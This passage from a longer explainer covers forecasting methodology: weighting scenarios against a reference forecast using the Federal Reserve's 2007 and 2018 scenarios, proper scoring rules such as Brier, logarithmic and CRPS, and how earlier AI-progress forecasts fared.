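All the information about likelihood comes from the reference forecast. A perfect match would make the mixture identical to the reference, so the method can't improve the forecast. It can show which scenarios might lead to which outcomes, and whether the set lacks a scenario for outcomes that have a real chance of happening. The forecaster still has to use judgement to choose a reference, instead of choosing the weights directly.

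### Turning a single path into a distribution

Many institutions publish only one figure for each scenario. In December 2007, the Federal Reserve Board's staff forecast 1.3% growth for 2008 in their baseline, with a 70% interval from 0.1% to 2.5%, but gave only a single figure, −0.4%, for their "credit crunch" scenario.

The simplest solution is to move the whole baseline curve to the scenario's figure. Adrian and colleagues do this in their 2026 paper and give the credit crunch a 70% interval of −1.6% to 0.8%.

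In 2025 they used entropic tilting, which changes the baseline as little as possible while making it agree with the published figure. "As little as possible" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

p₁(y) = k × e^(τ × s(y)) × p₀(y)

Here p₀ is the baseline and p₁ the scenario's distribution. If the published figure is a mean, s(y) is y. If it is a median, s(y) is 1 for values up to that median and 0 above it. The forecaster adjusts τ until the scenario's mean or median matches the published figure, and k makes the probabilities add up to one.

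If the published figure is a mean and the baseline is a bell curve, tilting just shifts the curve. If it is a median, the result can be odd. The baseline has only about 7% of its probability below −0.4%, and the credit crunch scenario must have 50% there, so tilting multiplies every probability below −0.4% by about 7 and every probability above it by about 0.54. The tilted distribution keeps the baseline's peak at 1.3%, and its 70% interval runs from −1.0% to 2.0%. The credit crunch scenario therefore has a 15% chance of growth above 2%, a rate higher than the baseline's central forecast.

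Adrian and colleagues read such shapes as a sign that the scenario lies where the baseline has little probability. Fixing three quantiles instead of one makes the shapes much less odd, but neither method can recover what the staff left out. A credit crunch probably makes growth harder to predict, yet shifting the baseline gives growth the same spread as in an ordinary year.

### The expected misclassification rate

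The next step is to measure how close a mixture is to the reference. Imagine that someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two distributions, draws a value from it, and shows an analyst only the value. The analyst works out the probability that it came from each distribution. The expected misclassification rate is the average probability she gives to the wrong one. For a mixture f and a reference p, it is

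π = ∫ f(y) p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy

If the two distributions don't overlap, the analyst always knows the answer and the rate is 0. The rate reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are identical, because she can then only say 50%. To see why it can't be higher, let r be the ratio f(y)/p(y), which averages 1 over the reference. The misclassification rate is the average of r/(1 + r), a function that rises more and more slowly as r grows. Variation in r can therefore only pull the average below 0.5, the function's value at r = 1.

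The rate can be close to 0.5 even when two distributions differ. For two bell curves with the same spread, it is about 0.47 if their centres are half a standard deviation apart, 0.40 at one standard deviation, and 0.22 at two. *Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a rate below about 0.4 indicates substantial disagreement.

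They also note that the measure gives relatively little weight to differences in the tails. This keeps it stable where the Kullback–Leibler divergence can become infinite, but it is a drawback for anyone worried about extremes. Suppose a reference gives a 5% chance that more than 60% of firms will be using AI, and a mixture gives 0.05%. If the two agree on everything else, the misclassification rate is still 0.488, although the mixture makes the extreme outcome a hundred times less likely.

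A computer then searches for the weights with the highest misclassification rate. A small penalty keeps every weight above zero. Without it, a tiny change in the inputs could move all the weight from one scenario to a nearly identical one. In the central bank examples, no scenario may have a higher weight than the baseline, because the staff regard the baseline as their central projection.

### December 2007

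Adrian and colleagues applied the method to the Federal Reserve Board's December 2007 scenarios, using two reference distributions from the same month, one from the New York Fed's staff and the other the average from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They converted both to growth between the last quarter of 2007 and the last quarter of 2008. The New York Fed's distribution gave a 25% chance that the economy would shrink over that period, and the survey's gave 7%.

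They left out one of the seven scenarios because its growth figure was the same as another's, so the method could not have told them apart. The remaining weights were:

| Scenario (growth in 2008) | New York Fed as reference | Survey as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1.3%) | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| Greater housing correction (0.9%) | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Credit crunch (−0.4%) | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Stronger domestic demand (1.7%) | 0.238 | 0.313 |
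| More room to grow (1.9%) | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| Greater cost pressure (1.2%) | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Interest rates as markets expect (1.6%) | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| *Misclassification rate, baseline alone* | 0.396 | 0.419 |
| *Misclassification rate, mixture* | 0.430 | 0.452 |

The credit crunch has a weight of 0.24 with one reference and 0.01 with the other, although the scenarios are the same. No scenario may have more weight than the baseline, and the credit crunch is one of three that reached this cap, so they are tied with the baseline at 0.238. The result therefore doesn't show what weight the credit crunch would have had without the cap.

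With the New York Fed's distribution as the reference, the six scenarios raised the misclassification rate only from 0.40 to 0.43. The mixture had too little probability in the low tail. Calculated from the published parameters, it gives the economy about a 22% chance of shrinking, close to the reference's 25%, but only about a 2% chance of shrinking by more than 2%, against roughly 10% in the reference. The staff had a scenario for a mild recession but none for a severe one. Adrian and colleagues add that the model behind all the scenarios lacked the fire sales and bank runs that make a financial crisis self-reinforcing.

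The scenarios matched the survey better, but that doesn't make the survey the better forecast, because scenarios close to the baseline can easily match a distribution that assigns little probability to trouble. The cap also made the match with the survey worse. "More room to grow" on its own had a misclassification rate of 0.469 against the survey, a closer match than the mixture's 0.452, because the mixture had to include at least as much of the baseline as of that scenario.

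The housing scenario's weight was only about 0.01 because the scenario was so close to the baseline that it did not help match either reference. This weight does not measure how likely a housing slump was, either.

### The backstop as an alarm

In the 2025 version, Adrian and colleagues added a backstop to the set of scenarios. This is the artificial scenario with a wide spread that served earlier as a residual. Its median is the median of the named scenarios' medians, its 15% quantile is the lowest of theirs, and its 85% quantile is the highest of theirs. If the backstop receives a lot of weight, the named scenarios probably don't cover part of the reference.

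The backstop had a weight of 0.27 for December 2007, the same as the baseline, but only 0.08 for December 2018. The credit crunch scenario had a weight of 0.08 in the 2007 run, probably in part because the backstop covered some of the same low growth. That run also used a third reference, which the New York Fed calculated retrospectively with a statistical method that didn't exist in 2007. In their 2026 paper, the same authors reject that reference for 2007 because it could introduce hindsight, and they leave out the backstop. They add that writing a new scenario for whatever is missing is often more useful than a backstop.

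### December 2018

By December 2018, the economy was calmer and the scenarios were more varied. The baseline had growth of 2.4% for 2019, and the alternatives included a recession caused by the financial system, with growth of −0.7%. Measured against the New York Fed's statistical distribution, the baseline alone already had a misclassification rate of 0.481, and the mixture reached 0.492. In the mixture, the baseline had a weight of 0.48, three mild alternatives had between 0.13 and 0.17 each, and the recession had 0.07.

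The Federal Reserve Board's own statistical distribution was very close to the baseline. Using it as the reference raised the baseline's weight to 0.87 and lowered the recession's to 0.003. The mixture's rate was 0.491, slightly below the baseline's 0.493, presumably because the penalty forces some weight onto scenarios that don't help. Even in a quiet year, with a nearly perfect match in both cases, the recession's weight differed between the two references by a factor of more than 20.

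Adrian and colleagues then matched growth and inflation together. The weight on a slowdown abroad rose from 0.17 to 0.38 because that scenario best reproduced the reference's lower inflation. The weight on the scenario in which consumers and firms are more sensitive to interest rates fell from 0.13 to 0.03. The weights in an AI forecast could likewise differ a lot depending on whether the forecaster matched adoption alone or adoption and time horizons together.

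### Why the weights are generally not probabilities

These weights measure how much each scenario helps to reproduce the reference, given the other scenarios in the set. Adrian and colleagues warn that although the weights have the form of probabilities, they generally do not measure how likely each scenario is.

An invented example shows the difference. A forecaster has two scenarios for AI adoption, an ordinary one and a surge. In the ordinary scenario, the chance that more than half of US firms will be using AI at the end of 2028 is 2%. The table gives the weight on the surge that makes the mixture match a reference exactly on this question, ignoring the cap and the penalty:

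| Chance of more than 50% in the surge | Weight if the reference gives 25% | Weight if the reference gives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.03 |

A milder surge must have a higher weight for the mixture to reach the same 25%. The weight can therefore triple even if everyone's estimate of the likelihood of a surge stays the same.

The weights are probabilities when the scenarios are mutually exclusive, cover every possible outcome, and come from the same model as the reference forecast. Suppose a forecaster simulates 10,000 futures with one model of AI progress and groups them by doubling time. If 2,500 fall into the fast group, its weight is 0.25, which is also its probability under the model. But she can find that probability by counting the simulations, so she hardly needs the method for deriving weights.

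Weights and probabilities are hard to keep separate in practice. Adrian and colleagues offer a summary of the 2018 results as a template, and it places almost half the weight on the baseline "materializing". Most policymakers would read that as a 48% chance.

### Trend extrapolation as a reference for AI

The method is starting to spread. Adrian and colleagues mention applications at the Banque de France and the Bank of England, where the references include a survey of forecasters and a survey of firms. Although central banks have decades of data from which to build a reference, the statistical references in these papers extend only about one year ahead. A reference for AI at the end of 2028 has to extend further with much less data.

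One way to build a statistical forecast is to extend a trend and estimate the uncertainty from the errors of similar past forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the unit costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. For each year in the data, they averaged the previous five yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost and assumed that costs would keep changing at that average rate. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead, to compare with actual costs.

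They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, which moves by a constant amount each year plus a random shock that never wears off. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, which accumulate, and the faster-growing τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because a surprisingly good or bad year tended to spill over into the next. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, one formula described the errors well across all the technologies. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, they then estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

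Yearly readings of a time-horizon trend that begins in 2023 provide only three changes by early 2026, but the formula needs more than three to give a finite answer. METR's trend since 2019 provides about seven changes, and its projection of about 500 hours at the end of 2028 can serve as the median.

The interval's width depends on how noisy progress is from year to year. With an invented standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logarithms, an approximate version of the corrected formula gives an 80% interval of about 170 to 1,500 hours. But Farmer and Lafond found that progress is also noisier in technologies that improve faster. Extending that relationship to METR's trend gives a standard deviation of about 1.0 and an interval of 13 to 19,000 hours. AI systems had already passed the lower end of that interval by autumn 2026, and it is too wide to help much in setting the weights.

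That extension is doubtful. The fastest-improving technology in the data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a little over half each year, while the time horizon has grown more than threefold a year. The researchers also did not test their method on measures of capability. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that had not improved significantly over the whole record. A forecaster in the past would not have known which to drop, so the errors may make progress look more dependable than it was.

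An adoption forecast needs a scale that keeps the share below 100%. One option is to extend the trend in the logarithm of the odds (the share of firms using AI divided by the share not using it). With the Census Bureau's figures, this gives about 50% at the end of 2028, compared with 43% if the share itself is extended in a straight line. The Census series is too short to estimate the forecast's likely errors, so a forecaster would need to run the same kind of test on earlier technologies that firms adopted, including those that stalled.

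### Forecasting platforms as a reference

The weights could also be derived from the distributions that people enter on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus. Forecasters there can account for things that a trend leaves out, such as new laws or a chip shortage. For this to work, the platform's question must use the same quantity, date and resolution criterion as the scenarios, and the platform must publish the whole distribution. A median alone would not determine the weights, and neither would LEAP's predicted vote shares.

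The platform's forecasters should also have a record of good calibration over two or three years, which is much harder to establish than one over a few weeks. They need to be independent of the people who wrote the scenarios. If many of them had raised their forecasts because they had read a vivid account of an AI surge, the method would give the surge a high weight and seem to confirm the story.

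A reference forecast based on trends would probably give different weights from one taken from a platform. When policymakers disagree about which reference to use, Adrian and colleagues recommend publishing the weights for each candidate and treating their spread as a measure of how far the weights can be trusted. In December 2007, the weight on the credit crunch scenario ranged from 0.01 to 0.24.

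## How is a projection scored once the outcome is known?

Scenario weights can come from judgement, a panel or a reference distribution, but once the outcome is known, anyone can score them with the same formulas. A good score requires both calibration and sharpness. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so about a quarter of the scenarios she gives a 25% chance occur. Sharpness is how concentrated her distributions are, regardless of the outcome. For example, an interval of 35% to 41% is sharper than one of 20% to 60%.

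Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible, meaning that its distributions are narrow, while staying calibrated. Their simulation drew 10,000 outcomes, each from a distribution whose centre changed at random. An ideal forecaster knew every centre, while a "climatological" forecaster ignored the centres and gave the same wide distribution each time. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% of the time and the climatological forecaster's 90.7%, so both were calibrated, but the climatological intervals were about 40% wider and much less useful.

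### Grading the weights

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number that reflects both qualities. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the weights and what happened, counting the scenario that occurred as 1 and the others as 0:

B = (w₁ − o₁)² + (w₂ − o₂)² + … + (wₙ − oₙ)²

The logarithmic score uses only the weight on the scenario that occurred:

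L = −ln(w)

The ranked probability score is for scenarios with a natural order, such as slow, continued and fast progress. It compares running totals instead of single weights. With three scenarios,

R = (W₁ − O₁)² + (W₂ − O₂)²

W₁ is the weight on the slowest scenario, and W₂ is the combined weight on the slowest two. O₁ is 1 if the slowest scenario occurred and 0 if not. O₂ is 1 if either of the slowest two occurred and 0 if not.

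The invented adoption example gave weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 to slow, continued and fast progress. They would score as follows:

| Scenario that occurs | Brier | Logarithmic | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 0.375 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| Slow or fast | 0.875 | 1.39 | 0.625 |

Unlike the other scores, the ranked score gives credit for a near miss. Suppose one forecaster gives probabilities of 0.1 to slow, 0.6 to continued and 0.3 to fast progress, while another gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If progress turns out to be fast, both have a Brier score of 0.86 and a logarithmic score of 1.20. But the first forecaster has the better ranked score, 0.50 against 0.85, because she put most of her remaining probability on the scenario next to the correct one. The ranked score only makes sense if the scenarios can be ordered along a single scale. The British scenarios can't be, since "Slow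 Burn" and "Open Frontier" share the same capability trajectory.

The logarithmic score has no upper limit, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 2. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that happens receives a logarithmic penalty of 4.6, and one who gives it 0% receives an infinite penalty that no later success can offset. An infinite penalty suits a planner who could be ruined by an event the forecaster called impossible, but it also means that rounding a small probability down to 0% could decide a whole tournament.

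### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting something other than what she believes. It is "strictly proper" if any other report makes her expected score worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give general proofs, but the proof for the Brier score of a yes-or-no event takes only a few lines.

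Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, and reports p. To keep the algebra short, count only the squared error on "yes", which is half of the full Brier score. With probability q the event happens and her penalty is (1 − p)². Otherwise her penalty is p². She therefore expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's report, p, does not affect q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so she does best only by reporting the probability she actually believes.

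The same argument applies to the ranked probability score. Each of its terms is the squared error for a yes-or-no event, such as "progress is slow or continued", and honest weights minimize the expected value of every term. Under the logarithmic score, a dishonest report worsens the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure used earlier to tilt a baseline towards a scenario.

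Without the square, forecasters could improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. If the penalty were the distance between the reported probability p and the outcome, a forecaster who believed the probability was q would expect a penalty of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is q + p(1 − 2q). For any q below 50%, this is lowest at p = 0, so someone who believed that a surge had a 25% chance would do best to report 0%.

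Gneiting and Raftery used real forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead, to show how badly an improper scoring rule can mislead. Each forecast combined five runs of a weather model, and the typical error was 55% larger than the spread of the runs suggested, so the forecasts were overconfident. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by various factors to find which gave the best average score over 16,015 observations. The best factor was between 1.6 and 2.4 under the four proper rules, but 0.05 under the improper "linear score", which is the probability density that the forecast assigned to the actual value. Using that factor would have made forecasts that were already too narrow twenty times narrower.

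The best factor also depended on which of the four proper rules was used. It was 2.41 under the logarithmic score and 1.62 under the continuous ranked probability score, described next. A proper rule gives the true distribution the best expected score. However, *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that the ranking of imperfect forecasts, which include all real ones, generally depends on the rule.

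### One scale for points and distributions

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the ranked score from a few ordered scenarios to a continuous quantity. For every possible threshold x, the forecaster has given a probability F(x) that the quantity will be x or less. Once the outcome y is known, the right answer for each threshold is 0 (if x is below y) or 1. The CRPS squares the difference at each threshold and adds up the results:

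CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

A point forecast of c is equivalent to a distribution whose cumulative probability jumps from 0 to 1 at c. The squared difference is 1 at every threshold between c and the outcome y, and 0 everywhere else. The area is therefore the distance between c and y, so the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. This means a point forecast of 36% and a full distribution can be scored on the same scale, in percentage points. The logarithmic score doesn't allow this comparison, because a point forecast gives no probability to any value except c and so almost always receives an infinite penalty.

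The CRPS also has an equivalent form that is easier to calculate:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the predictive distribution. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. Subtracting half the average distance between the two draws gives the forecaster credit for the uncertainty she stated.

### Scoring the adoption example

Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 0.5 to a scenario in which AI progress continues at its present pace. In that scenario, the forecaster expects 38% of US firms to be using AI at the end of 2028, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Progress does continue at that pace, and the share turns out to be 41%.

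Someone who knows which scenario occurred can apply the logarithmic score to the scenario and the share together. The forecaster's probability density for both is the weight times the conditional density. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the penalty splits into two parts:

−ln(0.5) − ln(0.0753) = 0.69 + 2.59 = 3.28

The 0.69 is the penalty for the weight on the scenario that occurred, and it would be the same for any adoption figure. Equal weights on the three scenarios would have given a penalty of 1.10. The 2.59 is the penalty for the conditional forecast. It would have been 2.31 if the share had been exactly 38%, so the three-point miss added only 0.28.

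The two parts of the score can show what a forecaster got wrong. Suppose a rival gave continued progress a weight of only 0.2 but predicted a share of 41% if it occurred, with a standard deviation of 3 points. He loses 1.61 on the weight and 2.02 on the conditional forecast, for a total of 3.63. His overall score is worse than hers, although he was better at predicting how adoption responds to progress. If this pattern persisted over many rounds, a client would do well to combine her weights with his conditional forecasts.

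The two parts can't be compared with each other, though, because a probability density depends on the units. If the forecaster wrote the share as 0.41 instead of 41, the 2.59 would become −2.02, but the 0.69 and the gap between her and her rival would stay the same. Comparisons are therefore safe only between forecasters, one part at a time.

The mixture can be scored as a whole even if nobody can tell which scenario occurred. Its logarithmic penalty for an outcome of 41% is 3.21, slightly lower than 3.28 because the fast scenario also assigned a small probability to 41%.

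The next table gives the CRPS of the mixture and of a rival point forecast of 36%, for three possible outcomes:

| Share of firms using AI | Mixture | Point forecast of 36% |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 41% | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 55% | 10.7 | 19.0 |

The mixture scores much better than the point forecast if the share ends at 41%, but worse if it ends at 37%. The point forecast scores better whenever the share ends between about 32% and 38%. The mixture assigns that range a probability of about 28%, so even a forecaster whose distribution was exactly right would score worse than the point forecaster more than a quarter of the time. She would still do better on average, with an expected score of 5.7 compared with the point forecaster's 8.1.

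### Intervals and the probability integral transform

Many forecasters publish only intervals, which can be checked by their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A forecaster's 80% intervals should contain about eight in ten outcomes. But a forecaster with no skill could achieve this by making four of every five intervals extremely wide and the fifth extremely narrow.

Gneiting and Raftery recommend an interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. At an outcome of 41%, the mixture's interval of 29% to 57% would score 28, while the faulty interval of 34% to 46%, which came from averaging the ends of the three scenarios' intervals, would score 12. At an outcome of 50%, the mixture's interval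 would still score 28, but the faulty one would score 52.

The probability integral transform (PIT), used earlier to show that averaged forecasts are too wide, draws on the whole forecast distribution, whereas an interval uses only two points of it. In the adoption example, the mixture gave a 65% probability to a share at or below the observed 41%, so the PIT value is 0.65. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

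Suppose a forecaster has ten PIT values:

0.03, 0.06, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.58, 0.77, 0.93, 0.96, 0.98

Five of the ten values lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, which means that five outcomes fell outside her 80% intervals when she should have expected two. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have five or more misses only about 3% of the time, so her distributions are probably too narrow.

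With more values, a histogram makes such patterns visible. Gneiting and colleagues describe the usual shapes. A U shape, like the one beginning to form here, often means the distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope across the histogram means they are biased.

A perfect forecaster produces a flat histogram, but a flawed one can too. Gneiting and colleagues include a forecaster who hands each task at random to one of three students. One always forecasts too high, another too low, and the third gives too wide a spread. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors offset one another almost exactly, so the histogram looks flat. The problem shows up in average scores, where this forecaster's CRPS is 0.61, worse than the ideal forecaster's 0.56.

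### How little one outcome shows

Gneiting and Raftery note that the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores measures the weight of evidence for one over the other. In the adoption example, that difference is 3.63 − 3.28 = 0.35, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.4. After the three-year wait for the outcome, someone who started with no preference between the two forecasters should raise the probability that hers is the better account from 50% to 59%.

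Testing calibration also takes many outcomes. Suppose a client suspects that a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time. The client needs about 30 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a well-calibrated forecaster. With 32 questions, for example, the client could flag the forecaster if 11 or more outcomes fell outside the intervals. The client would then flag a forecaster with 80% coverage about 4% of the time, and one with 60% coverage about 80% of the time.

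Thirty questions about AI at the end of the same year are not independent. If AI systems improve faster than a forecaster expected, she is likely to be too low on time horizons, benchmark scores, company revenue and adoption all at once. When n results share a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.3 between hits and misses, this comes to 30/9.7, or about three. Adding questions hardly helps, because even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth no more than 3.3 independent ones.

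A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but the adoption example suggests that it is plausible. In that example, the 80% interval has a 99% chance of containing the outcome if progress continues at its present pace, but only about a 60% chance if progress is slow or fast. If 30 quantities all depended on the pace of progress in this way and had nothing else in common, their hits and misses would have a correlation of about 0.22, and the 30 results would be worth about four independent ones. There is even less evidence for judging the scenario weights. Only one scenario occurs per period, so the end of 2028 will provide a single test of the weights, however many quantities the forecaster predicted.

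Comparing forecasters on the same questions helps somewhat, because part of their good or bad luck is shared. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores on different questions are not directly comparable, because some are harder. Meteorologists often adjust for difficulty with a skill score, which measures the improvement over a simple reference forecast. With the 36% point forecast as the reference, the mixture's skill at an outcome of 41% is 1 − 2.65/5, or 0.47. But skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. For the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible only as the number of independent forecasts grows, and there are few independent forecasts about AI.

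### When no scenario fits

Even if none of the scenarios occurs, anyone can still score the scenario-weighted mixture against the actual share of firms using AI. If the forecaster offered the mixture as an unconditional forecast, she can't excuse a poor score by saying that her scenarios left out what happened.

The weights can also be scored if she included a residual scenario. If she gave "none of these" a weight of 0.1, her logarithmic penalty would be 2.30. Without a residual, she in effect gave 0% to what happened, so the penalty is infinite. The Brier score is less severe, at 1.375 for her original weights and 1.11 if she had reduced each of them by a tenth to make room for a residual of 0.1.

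A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If progress continues at its present pace, the adoption estimates for slow and fast progress can't be scored. A forecaster still has reason to make them carefully, because she doesn't know in advance which scenario will occur. Under the combined logarithmic score, her best strategy is to report honest weights and an honest distribution for every scenario she thinks possible.

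A scenario's assumptions often hold for a while and then fail, or hold only roughly. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) faced both problems in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. The hub's teams projected infections, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead, usually under four scenarios that combined two uncertain drivers, such as vaccine uptake and the contagiousness of a new variant. A poor result could come from wrong assumptions or bad models, so Howerton and colleagues tried to separate the two.

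The evaluators first discarded all weeks after an unforeseen variant had reached at least half of infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario's assumptions with recorded vaccination rates and later research on the variants, and kept the one or two closest scenarios before scoring the projections. They chose scenarios by their assumptions because choosing them by the accuracy of their projections would have automatically made the models look good.

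If the models had been well calibrated and the selection right, the selected scenarios and weeks should have had the best scores, but they did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a projection scored better despite resting on less accurate assumptions. Howerton and colleagues also concede that choosing the scenario afterwards favours scenario projections over ordinary forecasts, which get only one attempt. They suggest that rerunning the models with corrected assumptions would be a better test.

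Climate researchers can correct for wrong assumptions without running the old models again. Emissions depend on human behaviour, so a model with perfect physics would still have predicted the wrong temperature if its makers had assumed too much carbon dioxide in the air, as the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) explains. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared projections with observations on both the warming and the warming per unit of "forcing", the heating effect of greenhouse gases and other influences.

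An adoption forecast could be treated in the same way. Suppose a forecaster assumed that time horizons would double four times and predicted that adoption would rise by 16 percentage points. If time horizons doubled only three times and adoption rose by 12 points, her forecast was four points too high, but her estimate of four points per doubling was right. This check works only if the relationship is close to a straight line, which is a reasonable approximation for warming and forcing but untested for AI adoption. It also tests only her understanding of how adoption responds to progress. She still overestimated the pace of progress, so a planner who relied on her forecast would have expected too much adoption.

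### When the event has not happened yet

Forecasts of dates raise another problem, because the event may not have happened by the time of scoring. Leaving out such cases is a mistake, as Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* with 10,000 simulated product failures. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. Scoring only those early failures rewarded early predictions, so a forecaster who systematically predicted failure too early ranked ahead of one who used the same information correctly.

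The solution is to treat every date after the cutoff as the same result, "not yet". For a full distribution, the CRPS then counts only the thresholds before the cutoff. If the event has not happened by the cutoff, the logarithmic penalty is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to "not yet". With these changes, the better forecaster scored better in the simulation. The method also works for time horizons that METR reports only as "at least 16 hours", as long as the limit is fixed in advance.

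Taggart and colleagues prove that medians and other quantiles can still be scored fairly after a cutoff, but the mean generally cannot, because it depends on how late the late dates are. Even scores for medians may reveal little. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, a forecaster with a median in mid-2027 has an error of at least a year and a half. Kokotajlo's median of December 2030 and Lifland's of January 2035 would both have an error of zero, and only their full distributions, which give different probabilities of arrival before 2029, could separate them.

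## How well have earlier projections done?

Few AI forecasts have come due, and most that have were separate estimates of single quantities. Their results show how well forecasters predict AI progress, but not how well they weight scenarios. Epidemiologists and energy analysts have longer forecasting records, which also let us judge conditional forecasts and, in one case, a crude set of scenario weights.

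### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results AI systems went on to achieve:

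| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by much more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one independent test than to four.

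Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer for AI but further off for climate technology.

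Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were also all close to zero, so accuracy was little help in deciding whose long-run estimates to believe. Accuracy up to 2025 may be a better guide to forecasts for 2028, which is much nearer, but the tournament can't provide evidence of this yet because its next questions resolve in 2030.

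An older record shows how much such grades can depend on the grader. Rethink Priorities published a check of AI researchers' milestone forecasts from a 2016 survey and gave them a Brier score of 0.21. On the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the researchers did only slightly better. The score was 0.19 before the author changed their mind about two milestones, one involving the computer game StarCraft.

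### Forecasts one year ahead

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Many worked in AI, mostly with no more than five years' experience, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by a research group that tracks AI trends, compares their median answers with the results:

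| Quantity | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
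| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(Two of the starting values rose during the survey because OpenAI announced a new system, o3.)

The forecasters predicted most of the benchmark gains and erred in both directions. They greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Epoch AI suggests that real-world effects were harder to predict partly because there was less good data to extrapolate. Over one year, forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

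Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It abolished a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

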